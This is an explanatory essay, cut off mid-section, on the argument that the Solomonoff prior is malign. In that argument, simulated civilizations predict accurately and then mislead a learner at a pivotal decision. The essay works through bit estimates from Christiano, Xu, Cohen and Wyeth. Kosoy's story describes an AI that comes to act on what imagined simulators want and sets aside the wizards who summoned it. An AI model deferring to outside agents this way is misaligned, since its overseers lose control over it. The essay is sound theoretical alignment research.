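# Defenses against malign priors in induction, and the case that they are not needed

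## How a predictor's own hypotheses could mislead it

Induction is reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not. The mathematical theory of induction describes a learner that starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight, and then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predict its observations well. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general scheme of this kind. Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions.

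A malign prior puts much of its weight on hypotheses that predict well for a while and then mislead the learner on purpose. Programs have no purposes of their own, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in a 2016 blog post that agents inside them could. Some short programs generate whole universes. Agents might evolve in such a universe, realize that somebody elsewhere is making predictions with a prior that includes their universe's program, and arrange for that program to output accurate predictions until a false one would serve them. Christiano thought that such agents probably control the largest part of the prior whenever someone uses it for a decision that matters. Researchers who study the theory of induction have argued ever since about whether he is right and what a learner could do if he is.

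### The Solomonoff prior

Fix a universal machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program, and write $|p|$ for the length of a program $p$ in bits. The Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior, gives each program the weight $2^{-|p|}$. The probability that the learner's data begin with a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins that way:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-|p|}$$

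The sum leaves out any program that only adds unread bits to a shorter one. To predict the next bit, the learner compares $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. Leon Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, starts by interpreting the weight $2^{-|p|}$ as the probability of writing the program $p$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

The prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Suppose the learner has seen 01010101 and two programs fit the data, with lengths invented for illustration. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 28 bits long and prints 01 four times, then 1s forever, using its eight extra bits to encode the switch. Their weights are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-28}$, so the shorter one weighs 256 times as much. If these were the only two programs, the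 learner would give the next bit a probability of 256/257, about 99.6%, of being 0. Seeing a 0 would then rule out the longer program.

The scheme is appealing because it limits how much more the learner can lose than any of its hypotheses, where the loss on each observation is $-\log_2$ of the probability given to it beforehand. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that on any sequence, the total loss of a weighted mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most $-\log_2 w$, where $w$ is that hypothesis's starting weight. If a 1,000-bit program describes the world correctly, the learner will lose at most 1,000 bits more than that program does over the whole future. This guarantee is the same whether the learner makes its errors early, on unimportant questions, or late, on the one that matters, and the malign-prior argument depends on this.

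No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior's predictions exactly, so Solomonoff induction is a theoretical ideal. There are also many Solomonoff priors, one for each choice of universal machine $U$. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so program lengths on the two machines stay within a constant of each other. But the constant can be large, and Sterkenburg points out that the ratio between the probabilities two such priors assign to a particular sequence can be anything.

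### From a short program to a false prediction

The shortest way to produce an output is sometimes indirect. Mark Xu (2020) illustrates this in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with a made-up version of Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so for nearly every task the shortest program in the made-up language is exec followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. Programs written this way lose any safety features that the made-up language had over ordinary Python.

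Suppose the learner has to predict what a certain person will type. Xu lists four programs that could do it: one simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, one the Earth, one our universe from the beginning of time, and one a different universe in which somebody is simulating ours. The weights ignore running time, so a program isn't penalized for needing a large computation. A universe may take fewer bits to describe than a planet, because its starting conditions are simpler. If the other universe is simpler still, the fourth program could be the shortest of all, just as the detour through exec was. Whoever runs the simulation in that universe would then control the learner's predictions.

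Christiano's attack begins with a short program that simulates a rich world. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule based on their neighbors' states, shows how little code such a world can need. A lawful universe that runs for long enough may well produce evolution, and with it agents who have preferences and gradually gain control of more of their surroundings. The program itself contains only the physics and the starting conditions, with no instructions about agents.

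The agents study their physics and find it very simple. They infer that some short program generates their universe, and that this program carries weight for anyone, anywhere, who predicts with a Solomonoff prior. They cannot observe how the program turns their universe into a string of bits. Every such program needs an output channel, a feature of the universe from which it reads the bits it prints. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 on, prints 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control what this program predicts by moving iron. But the program is much too complicated to carry real weight, so careful agents would look for the simplest channels they could control, and would use many at once. In the Game of Life, for instance, they might try to control the region around the cells that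 were alive at the start, since those cells are easy to specify. A program can start reading at a very late time without becoming much longer, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

The agents then simulate other universes, look for learners who are using a Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, and feed into their own channels the observations that such a learner would have. This makes them simulators in the relevant sense. They control the predictions of a hypothesis and will falsify them when it suits them, which makes the hypothesis malign. Most civilizations might never try this, but Christiano noted that their reluctance makes little difference when measured in bits. If only one civilization in a thousand tries, the malign hypotheses lose ten bits.

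The simulators predict correctly for a long time. As the learner takes weight away from programs that err, the simulators' share grows, as does that of every other accurate program. Eventually the learner faces a decision the simulators care about. In one of Xu's examples, the question is which program people should write and run next, and a single false answer could lead them to run one that brings the simulators into existence. The learner will soon discover the error and discard the hypothesis, but by then the simulators will have what they wanted.

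In the example, the 28-bit program that predicts well and later lies was longer than the 20-bit one that just predicts well. Xu argues that such a program must be longer only when the lie is in the code. Here the code contains a universe and an output channel, and the simulators devise the plan to lie, including when to do it, so the plan adds nothing to the length. This seems correct, but it doesn't settle whether a universe plus a channel is short enough to compete. That depends on the length of the true hypothesis, which describes the real source of the data and includes no plan to mislead.

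### Bridge rules and the anthropic update

If a learner's observations come from a camera, the true hypothesis has to describe more than the laws of physics. Lang notes that a hypothesis that predicts such a stream must describe both the universe and the observer's location in time and space. The second description, called the bridge rule, has to single out one planet, one device on that planet, and the way the device turns light into bits. The laws of physics contain none of this information, which may take a great many bits to specify.

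The simulators have to find the same camera, but they might need less description length to do so than the true hypothesis does. Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. A Solomonoff prior doesn't favor data that come from a thinking machine over data from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so the true hypothesis needs extra length to rule such places out. Simulators want to influence decision makers, so they have no reason to imitate a dust cloud. Caring only about decision makers gives them most of the information needed to locate the right planet, without adding length.

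This gain is the anthropic update: simulators predict only for learners whose decisions matter and whose prior favors the simulators' own universe. A little arithmetic shows how it works. Let the true hypothesis be $T$ bits long. Let the targets that interest the simulators make up a fraction $f$ of all possible targets, counted by prior weight. Simulators who spread their predictions over those targets alone, and ignore the rest, give each of them $1/f$ times the share it would otherwise have. That saves $s=\log_2(1/f)$ bits. On the other side is the cost of having simulators at all, call it $A$ bits, which covers their universe, their output channel and the chance that they never make the attempt. The malign hypotheses then behave like a program of length

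$$A+T-s$$

and they outweigh the true hypothesis whenever $s$ is larger than $A$. Take invented figures again: a true hypothesis of 1,300 bits, a cost of 70 for the simulators and a saving of 100. The malign side comes to 1,270 bits and has about a billion times the weight. Notice that the length of the bridge rule doesn't appear in the final comparison. What counts is how much of it the simulators can skip.

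To make the same saving, a program with no agents in it would have to define in code what an important decision is and what it means to base one on this particular prior. The second definition requires a description of the machine $U$ written in the language of $U$, and even a compact interpreter of that kind may be longer than the programs for the simplest universes. Simulators can leave this description out. They notice that their own physics has an unusually short description in one particular language, and they conclude that they can influence learners whose priors use that language. The forum writer interstice called this the lexical update in a January 2020 post, which the discussion forum LessWrong lists on its page of *Malign Prior Arguments*. On the lexical reading, the simulators' advantage is at least the length of the description of $U$ that they leave out, and they have it because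 of the universe they happen to live in.

Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes at length, reaches a similar conclusion by counting copies. Suppose two universes have the same physics. Predictoria contains the learner, and Adversaria contains a civilization that has spread everywhere and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. The program for the real Predictoria consists of the physics, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the learner's planet. The program for a simulation consists of the same physics, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to that simulation. Adversaria's computers and plans add no length because they develop from its starting conditions. If the two programs are about equally long, each simulation gets about as much weight as the real Predictoria, and a trillion of them outweigh it by about 40 bits. Dai says explicitly that this requires civilizations like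 Adversaria's to be a common enough outcome. Wyeth thinks the question comes down to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than the pointer to the learner, and finds the answer unclear.

### The advantage ratio

Let $\varepsilon$ be the total prior weight of all the malign hypotheses and $\delta$ the prior weight of the true one. The ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ is called the advantage ratio, and in the accounting above it is roughly $2^{\,s-A}$.

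Evidence does nothing to change the ratio as long as the simulators behave. If the malign hypotheses and the true one give the same predictions, every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, and after a billion correct predictions the ratio is what it was at the outset. It starts to matter when they disagree. Leave all other hypotheses aside, and suppose that the simulators all tell the same lie at the same moment. The learner then gives the lie a probability of

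$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\delta}$$

With a ratio of 1/100, the learner gives a probability of about 1% to something false, which is tolerable for many purposes. With a ratio of 1 the probability is 50%, and with a ratio of a billion the learner is almost certain of something false. The ratio also limits how many mistakes the learner can make. If hypotheses make definite predictions and the learner predicts the outcome with more total weight behind it, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis never loses any weight, so there can be at most $\log_2(1+\varepsilon/\delta)$ mistakes, or about 30 for a ratio of a billion.

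Xu put figures on several of these costs in 2020. They are guesses, and he presents them as guesses.

| Quantity | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| A universe that gives rise to agents, with its output channel | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |
| Information in the observations behind an important decision | at least about a million bytes | about 8 million |
| Anthropic update | a factor of a million to a billion | 20 to 30 |
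| Extra gain from caring only about important decisions | a factor of 1,000 | 10 |

The first row is based on the Game of Life. Hobbyists competing to write the shortest programs have implemented its rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and a friend of Xu's estimated that the 6-byte version contains closer to 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and at most 2 for the channel, for a total of about 16 bytes. The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate. A pattern of ten live cells can grow without limit, and in a related game a pattern of twelve can copy itself, but a pattern that leads to intelligence would have to do much more.

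The anthropic update is Xu's estimate of what fraction of universes use a version of the prior that suits a given set of simulators, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion. Simulators who ignore the other universes can devote proportionally more predictive effort to these. The additional thousandfold gain comes from ignoring decisions that don't matter.

With these numbers, the formula makes the attack look weaker than the prose suggests. The gains in the last two rows total at most 40 bits, while the simplest universe in the first row takes 80 bits to specify. Christiano guessed that simulators take far fewer, 20 to 30 bits or less. Set against gains of 30 to 40 bits, his guess puts the simulators ahead by about ten bits, a factor of about a thousand. On Xu's own figures, the megabyte in the second row could make up the shortfall. Xu argues that observations good enough to establish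 that the learner is using a certain prior for an important decision contain so much information that only programs of a million bytes or more will fit them, though he concedes "some cart-horse issues" with this estimate. A program that begins with a simple universe can use nearly all of that length for details that make the inhabitants care about this very decision. But the true hypothesis can use the same million bytes to specify its camera, so the megabyte doesn't give simulators a lead.

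Xu's case needs only one universe that is simple compared with the other programs that predict the learner's data equally well, and whose inhabitants want to interfere. This helps his case, because it could hold even if most agents were too complicated or not interested in interfering. He describes the argument as closer to a claim that something exists than to a claim about all universes.

### Which learners the attack threatens

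Xu suspects that the problem comes partly from how odd Solomonoff induction is, with its unlimited computation and strange notion of simplicity. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, disagrees in a review posted beneath Xu's essay. She argues that the attack threatens any learner that favors simple explanations, is Cartesian (its hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs and outputs and do not treat it as part of the world), and can reason well enough to work out what kinds of simulators might exist and what they would want.

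Kosoy makes the case with a story. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being, whom they call the Holy One, to save their world. The being remembers nothing, but it can reason, and it soon understands the laws of that world better than any scholar there. But those laws don't explain why it sees the world through the eyes of the Holy One, rather than as a milkmaid or a clump of seawater, and the being insists on a theory of its own observations. So it takes up what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to do. It finds that many of them would be inclined to simulate a world like this one, and that they would focus on the Holy One's point of view precisely so that the Holy One concludes it is in such a simulation. The simulation hypothesis explains the laws of the wizards' world no better than the hypothesis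 that the world isn't simulated, but it explains far better why the being is the Holy One. The being therefore starts to act on its best estimate of what the simulators want.

In the story, the puzzle about the milkmaid stands for the bridge rule. The story also shows how the attack might reach a learner with ordinary computing power. Solomonoff induction literally contains the simulators, since it runs every program. The Holy One doesn't run those programs and couldn't predict any one of the simulators' universes in detail, but its estimate of what they are like on average is enough to change its behavior. Kosoy concludes that it is dangerous to rely on a learner being too weak for metacosmology, and that a robust defense probably has to give up the Cartesian form. Kosoy acknowledges that this picture is informal. A formal treatment would have to cover learners that reason about universes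 too big for them to compute, which Kosoy left for later work.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also considers predictors other than Solomonoff induction. In his argument, a powerful predictor thinks about which civilizations are likely to run simulations, and simulators influence pivotal decisions in other universes by running only a few short simulations that need little compute.

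Some critics doubt that simulators could get control of an output channel, or gain much weight if they did, including nostalgebraist (2024) in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* Others say that believing in simulators is correct if a sound prior favors them, or that the predictors people can actually build are not vulnerable. Those who take the threat seriously have proposed penalizing hypotheses for the computation they use, having the learner ask a human when its hypotheses disagree, and changing the prior or what the hypotheses describe.

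## The reply that attackers gain too little weight

Simulators can mislead a learner only if the advantage ratio is large enough. In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued that it isn't. He went through Christiano's 2016 post almost paragraph by paragraph and concluded that malign hypotheses do not make up most of the Solomonoff prior, mainly because simulators could not know how to carry out the attack. Christiano answered in the comments, and the two eventually exchanged estimates in bits for the separate steps.

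### Simulators who cannot see the output tape

Cohen first specifies the kind of Turing machine that runs the hypotheses. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. A table of instructions determines its next step from its internal state and the symbols under its heads. Cohen's version has a read-only input tape, work tapes that it can read and overwrite, and a write-only output tape. Random bits fill the input tape, so each machine assigns some probability to every possible output, and the prior is a weighted average over machines. The machines with $n$ states equally share a total weight of $6/(\pi^2n^2)$, which favors simple machines roughly as $2^{-|p|}$ favors short programs.

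The simulators and their universe are patterns on the machine's work tapes. They can discover the rules for those tapes, which are their laws of physics. But the machine never reads its output tape, so nothing on that tape affects anything they could observe. For every machine that writes a 1 in a certain situation, another of equal weight writes a 0 there and is otherwise identical, and the inhabitants of the two machines have the same experiences.

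In the comments, Cohen quantified this ignorance for a machine with ten states, two work tapes, one input tape and a two-symbol alphabet. The machine can read 8 combinations of symbols in each of its 10 states, so its table needs 80 output instructions. Each instruction can be to write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ possible output rules, more than $10^{38}$, and they are all equally likely even for simulators who know everything else about the machine. Guessing the right one at random therefore carries a penalty of about 127 bits. Cohen argues that intelligence can't improve these odds, because an agent guessing at something unknowable does no better on average than the distribution allows. He also doubts that sensible agents would act on such a guess. For example, a sensible agent choosing between a sure reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 would not flip a coin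 and then treat the gamble as a sure 1.

Cohen sees no reason for simulators to concentrate on special-looking places, such as the cells that were alive at the start of a Game of Life universe, and thinks that if anything they should avoid them. Simulators can matter only if their machine has a lot of weight once the learner has seen its data, so it must be one of the simplest machines with that output. Cohen reasons that if the output came from some simple corner of their universe, a much simpler machine could have produced it. The output therefore probably depends on the most complex features of their civilization, which are hard to rearrange and which most of their fellow citizens will want to leave alone. Cohen says that if he had to spend his own life trying to control the prior, his best plan would be to make the world go as he would like any watchers to believe worlds go, for instance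 by trying to prove that virtue is rewarded.

Christiano answers that the true hypothesis has the same problem. None of the $3^{80}$ output rules prints what a camera on Earth sees. The camera's data might be stored in the magnetization of a few spots on a hard drive, on a moving planet, and a machine needs many extra states to find and read them. Christiano therefore compares two tiny fractions of the ways to extend a given physics so that it outputs something, those that print the bits from this particular camera and those that print something an advanced civilization could arrange. He thinks the second fraction is vastly larger.

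Part of Christiano's reason is that simulators can send the same data through many channels at once. They might write it into the pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, into the highest-energy events in their universe, and into the memory of a quadrillion cameras. In a Game of Life universe, they could encode it in the successive values of one cell, which is far simpler to read than a hard drive made of cells. Most output rules are beyond anyone's control, and simulators can ignore those. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule that outputs a camera's bits and for which Christiano couldn't find a simpler alternative that outputs bits the simulators control.

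The symmetry between 0 and 1 is harmless too. Suppose the learner has seen the string $x$, and the simulators want it to expect a 1 next. They send $x$ followed by 1 as a series of photons, with one frequency standing for 1 and another for 0. If the machine reads the frequencies the other way around, it prints $x$ with every bit flipped, followed by 0, and the learner's data rule this out at the first bit. A wrong guess about the code therefore wastes the simulators' effort but never makes the learner expect a 0. The simulators lose one bit because there are two possible codes, but so does any hypothesis that has to specify how a camera's voltages become 0s and 1s.

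Cohen came to agree that the inhabitants know one thing about the output, namely that it is simple relative to the dynamics of their world. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, the output becomes more likely to contain it. He withdrew his description of their position as one of maximum uncertainty but still thought they had very little control.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here. Simulators don't have to know which channel is real, because the learner's data rule out the machines for which they guessed wrong, so having to guess only reduces their weight. Cohen's inference about simple corners is also weak, because a simple location can hold complicated contents. A machine without a civilization in it could not print a camera feed by reading a single cell. Christiano concedes that simulators are at a disadvantage because they come later in history than the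 camera, and because their universe has more going on in it, so a rule that looks for something interesting to read has more to choose from. He considers both effects small and calls his conclusion tentative.

### Whether a false prediction is suicide

Cohen argues that even if the simulators can send what they like, they still wouldn't lie. They believe they exist because somebody is running their machine for its predictions, and the run will end when the predictions fail. A faction that wants to end their world at exactly the right moment, for a small chance of changing another one, will have less support than a faction that wants to live. Everyone can follow the second faction's plan, since the output has evidently been satisfactory so far and they need only carry on as before.

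Christiano replies that nobody is running the machine. The Solomonoff prior is a mathematical object, and the learner he has in mind reasons about it abstractly, without simulating the simulators. The simulators also exist in infinitely many machines that share the same physics but print different outputs, so a lie removes weight only from the machines that print it. The suicide argument therefore fails for Solomonoff induction itself, where giving a hypothesis zero weight doesn't switch anything off.

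But the reply has a weakness, which Christiano acknowledges. If the learner only reasons about the simulators, their actions can't cause its beliefs. They have a motive to attack only if they think the learner's conclusions will match what they choose. If few civilizations reason this way, the malign hypotheses lose weight accordingly, and if none do, the whole argument fails. Christiano suggests a more robust version in which the learner simulates the early history of civilizations to check which of them commit to an attack. A civilization would then have an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment. He expected this question about decisions to be the main point of disagreement for many people.

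He also argued that the attempt takes few resources. A civilization that acts with a probability of 1%, and otherwise pursues its usual aims, loses $\log_2 100$ bits of weight, a little under 7. Cohen objected that this reduces the expected benefit as much as the resources used. If a pair of shoes isn't worth $100, a 1% chance of buying them isn't worth $1. Christiano answered that influence is not proportional to weight. If the simulators outweigh the true hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9% of the prediction. If they halve their probability of acting, they still control 99.8%. Reducing it to 1% leaves them ahead by 10 to 1, with about 91% of the prediction for a hundredth of the expected resources. The arithmetic is right, but the argument requires the simulators to start well over 7 bits ahead.

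### An anthropic update without simulators

Cohen's most durable objection accepts that the simulators gain weight through the anthropic update. Christiano had been able to describe that strategy in a few sentences, so Cohen asks why a short program couldn't carry it out directly. Such a program would sample from the prior, keep only the data streams on which somebody in an important position bases decisions, and print one of those. It would have the same advantage over the true hypothesis as the simulators do, but it would never betray the learner.

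In the accounting introduced earlier, a true hypothesis of $T$ bits competes with simulators at $A+T-s$, where $A$ is the cost of having simulators and $s$ is what the anthropic update saves. Cohen adds a third competitor. If the direct program takes $D$ bits, its effective length is

$$D+T-s$$

The saving and the description of the camera now appear on both sides and cancel, so the simulators outweigh the direct program only if $A$ is smaller than $D$. The simulators could have a billion times the weight of the true hypothesis and still be a negligible part of the prediction.

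Christiano anticipated a rival of this kind in 2016 and objected that it would need a description of the prior in the prior's own language, which simulators can leave out. Cohen answers that simulators have this overhead too. Advanced life arises only in universes whose physics can support general computation, so worlds where simple computations form on their own should be at least as common as worlds where simple life does. Christiano found it implausible that "a data stream that somebody would find it valuable to manipulate" could be the simplest thing to pick out of a universe. A program might just as well pick the sequence that appears most often, or the record of the highest-energy experiment, and simulators can arrange for either to contain what they want.

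### The estimates in bits

Cohen then estimated each step. The ranges are his 50% intervals for what his best guess would be after he spent an hour thinking and writing down his reasoning, so they measure how settled his opinion was more than how much anyone knows.

| What has to happen | Range (bits) | Best guess (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators emerge | 10–50 | 18 |
| The machine has printed nothing before they are ready | 10–30 | 18 |
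| They guess well about an output they can control | 18–150 | 40 |
| They decide to send the anthropically updated mixture | 8–35 | 15 |
| They decide to lie at some point | 1–12 | 5 |
| *For comparison:* a direct program for the anthropic update | 18–100 | 30 |

The five steps add up to 96 bits, against 30 for the direct program. On these numbers the malign hypotheses have about one part in $10^{20}$ of the weight, and no learner would need to worry about them. Nearly half of the 96 bits come from the third row, where Cohen penalizes the simulators for being unable to see the output tape. The suicide argument adds only the 5 bits in the fifth row, which represent Cohen's guess that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to influence their output are just trying to survive.

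Christiano asked whether the third row meant the simplest output channel that an advanced civilization can control with modest resources. Cohen replied that it meant a channel the civilization successfully controls, one that works in the way it expects. A channel that is merely controllable might take only 1 to 5 bits to specify under some definitions. Thinking in these terms led him to lower the row to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60. That range covers only the bits needed to specify an output channel that the simulators have guessed how to use and do control, not the total for a malign hypothesis or the margin by which it loses. With the new figure, the total falls to 81 bits, which still leaves the simulators 51 bits behind the direct program.

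Christiano's next suggestion would reduce Cohen's total by more. The direct program in the last row is allowed to search across possible worlds for important decisions. A malign hypothesis could likewise search across possible worlds for messages that some civilization has set up to influence the prior. This would replace the first three rows, and most of the fourth as well, since the search finds only civilizations that have already made the attempt. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits, but pointed out that the program would also need a way to combine conflicting messages and convert their physical form into bits. His preliminary view was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length.

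That makes the comparison close. If the search for messages takes 30 bits, give or take 15, and the simulators' remaining decisions take between 5 and 20, the malign side is between 10 bits ahead of the direct program and 35 bits behind it. Simulators would control nearly every important prediction if they were 10 bits ahead, and almost none if they were 35 bits behind. Christiano thought Cohen's allowance for the last two decisions, which amounts to one civilization in a million making the attempt, was surprisingly low but not indefensible. Both were guessing, and neither had a construction for either program. Cohen could still be right to be skeptical, but these estimates don't support his original margin of 66 bits.

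### Channels out of reach and the cost of computing

The forum writer X4vier put forward several shorter objections in 2018 and called them weak, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* collects a longer list with answers. Several concern what simulators can physically do. One is that most of our universe is too far away for humanity ever to affect, and the simplest places to read from may all be out of our reach. Another is that a program that reads one Game of Life cell from the first tick onward will have printed a long string before anything in that universe is alive.

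Christiano told X4vier, as he would later tell Cohen, that a program that predicts what a camera sees can't start reading at the beginning of time either. It needs an awkward starting point of its own, and simulators only have to find a channel that is simpler than that. X4vier answered that nearly all the length of the true hypothesis goes into saying where to read from, so simulators need a channel that is much less awkward. Christiano agreed that he needed this asymmetry, and said that simulators have it because they can choose the least awkward channel, while the camera is wherever somebody happened to put it. X4vier had also worried about programs that need an input channel as well as an output channel. Christiano expected the same reply to work there but admitted that he hadn't thought about that case as much.

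Some channels may be too fast for simulators, who can hardly simulate the Earth quickly enough to set a cell correctly at every tick. Xu answers that they can finish the computation first and broadcast the results later. If physics prevents them from controlling the fastest channels this way, they will use the simplest channel they can control. The objection shows that a channel is harder to use by some unknown amount, but not that it is too hard to use.

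The total computation required is a more serious matter. Simulators must run many kinds of universe to find their targets, and may also have to simulate their own to work out which channels to use. X4vier thought they might prefer to use those resources for things they value, such as happy copies of themselves. Xu replies that the computation required is largely fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that civilizations with a great deal of computing power will easily predict simpler universes.

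Christiano agreed with X4vier that the question was complicated and that his post had not argued for his answer. He thought the hardest case is one where predicting well requires an exact simulation of history. A hypothesis in the Solomonoff prior must match every bit, so simulators who reconstruct the learner's past only roughly will eventually get one wrong. If exact reconstruction takes enough computation, the actual prior, conditioned on real data, could be benign. This would not protect a learner that only reasons about the prior, because it can't tell an exact reconstruction from a rough one any better than the simulators can. Christiano also doubted that the computation required would stop all simulators. Only those in the largest universes need enough computing power, and limiting the attack to the largest 1% of universes would reduce the simulators' weight by less than 7 bits.

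This objection still stands. Nobody in these exchanges estimated how much computation an exact reconstruction takes, or how a civilization would weigh that use of computation against its other aims.

### Length, rivals and an unused prior

The objection that a malign program must be longer than an honest one fails when simulators devise the lie themselves. A better version is that the simulators must still single out the learner's data as their target, so their hypothesis contains everything in the true one plus some agents. But they pick at random among the streams they would like to influence, so the number of bits needed to specify a particular stream is the logarithm of the number of such streams. This may be much less than the length of a description of the camera. The only remaining penalty is for the chance that simulators will decide against lying, which Cohen put at 5 bits.

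Rival simulators may cancel one another out, because if their values differ, as many should want a given decision to go one way as the other. They might also foresee this and not try to influence it. Xu gives three answers. Weight falls so quickly with length that a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Different civilizations care about different decisions, so few may compete over any one of them. And a hundred equally influential civilizations could each act with a probability of 1%, so that each gets a hundredth of the prize in expectation and they seldom interfere with one another. Cole Wyeth adds, in a comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, that even without coordination, the values of such civilizations may have enough in common to push in one direction.

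Cancellation wouldn't make the predictions accurate anyway. Suppose that simulators outweigh the true hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, and their weight is split evenly between the two answers to a yes-or-no question. The learner then gives each answer about 50%, whatever the true hypothesis predicts. The learner would be safe only if simulators stayed away because they expected to cancel out, and that situation isn't stable. Christiano pointed out to X4vier that if most simulators stay away, those who remain have a lot of influence, which gives the others a reason to return. The number of attackers should settle at a level where they still hold most of the weight. X4vier accepted this argument.

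The objection that nobody would attack a prior that nobody uses is harder to dismiss. Humans have noticed that the Solomonoff prior may be malign, which makes them reluctant to base decisions on it. Civilizations elsewhere may reason the same way, leaving simulators with no targets. Xu replies that this symmetry fails if civilizations in some universes don't notice the danger or can't agree to avoid the prior. A civilization with enormous computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as it discovered the idea.

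That reply establishes that there are a few targets, and having few has mixed effects. If very few learners rely on the prior, simulators who care only about those learners can concentrate on them, so the anthropic update for each one grows. But the total reward shrinks, so fewer civilizations will think the effort worth the computation. Which effect is larger depends on the simulators' motives, which Christiano named as his main uncertainty. He thought the comparison of channels strongly favored the simulators, but he was much less sure that sophisticated civilizations would want to do this at all.

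### Wyeth's demands on the attacking universe

By 2025 Wyeth no longer thought the argument obviously flawed, but he listed what it requires. Some of these requirements concern Adversaria, the universe that contains the simulators. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there by itself. If the program had to spell out what intelligence is, pointing directly to the learner would be shorter than going through another universe. This is close to Cohen's argument for a direct program. Adversaria also needs a lot of accessible computing power. Its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects may be a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other civilizations like theirs, even though the prior through which they would all be acting can't be calculated in any computable universe.

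Adversaria must probably also evolve its simulators fairly quickly, because a program that refers to a very late moment may have to be long. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski, another researcher in the theory of agents. It conflicts with Xu's observation that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, partly because the two arguments assume different setups. Simulators who broadcast on a channel can wait for a moment that is easy to specify, or send a striking signal that tells a suitable program to start reading. Wyeth instead imagines a hypothesis that points to one particular simulation, which may not run at a moment that is easy to specify.

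Predictoria, the learner's universe, must also be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise Adversaria needs far more simulations to include it. Reasoning about Adversaria must be possible within Predictoria, at least approximately.

Each demand on this list lowers the attackers' weight by some number of bits, and some of these penalties are small. Suppose for illustration that one simple universe in ten meets each of the five other demands on Adversaria, and that the demands are independent. Together they lower the attackers' weight by about 17 bits, less than the 30 to 40 bits that Xu guessed simulators gain by choosing their targets. If one universe in a thousand meets each demand, the total penalty is about 50 bits and the attack fails. Wyeth gives no figures, so the list identifies the penalties without showing that they exceed the gains.

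Wyeth adds that even if everything on the list holds, Adversaria starts with no drastic lead over its alternatives and loses weight over time. The simulators are waiting for pivotal moments, which he takes to be moments with short descriptions, and such moments become rare. Only 1,023 strings are shorter than ten bits, so at most 1,023 of the first billion moments, or about one in a million, can have descriptions that short. Each time a pivotal moment passes without interference, the hypotheses that predicted interference there drop out, and the learner gradually rules out being in a simulation of that kind.

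Wei Dai had argued that simulators can avoid this loss by stopping the altered simulation after each intervention and using the computer for a new one, which starts from the real Predictoria's untouched history. Some simulations will then always match whatever the learner has seen so far. Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis must also specify when the interference comes. If simulators spread their lies evenly over a thousand pivotal moments, each lie gets only a thousandth of their weight, a loss of ten bits. That loss would hardly matter unless their lead were small. Wyeth grants that the learner is reassured slowly, and that fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, particularly around important decisions. He guesses that the Solomonoff prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

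## The reply that believing in simulators would be correct

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth recounts why he used to reject the argument. He regarded the Solomonoff prior as a sound way of weighing evidence, so he thought its probabilities should track reality. On this view, if the prior gives a high probability to the learner being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too. The learner would then be correct to believe it is in a simulation, even though Christiano describes this as an attack.

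This position grants everything that Cohen disputed. Suppose the simulators outweigh the true hypothesis by a billion to one, and that this ratio matches the actual number of learners, so that for every learner in an unsimulated world, a billion in simulations have had exactly the same observations and are about to see the simulators intervene. No learner can tell whether it is simulated. If they all predict an intervention, a billion are right for each one that is wrong, and no other rule would do better overall. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an early post on protecting induction from simulators, accordingly calls it "entirely rational" for someone who thinks aliens have made such copies to doubt being on Earth.

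The trouble is that the one learner who gets it wrong may be the only one with a whole universe at stake.

### An oracle that nobody deceives

David Matolcsi argues that a predictor could have good reasons to believe in simulators and be dangerous because of that belief. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* replaces Solomonoff induction with an oracle, an extremely intelligent machine that always tries honestly to predict the observable results of decisions. In the story, neighboring aliens are demanding territory from humanity. People ask the oracle how likely the President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war, and the demands are burdensome and unjust, so the President is more likely to approve if they go to war.

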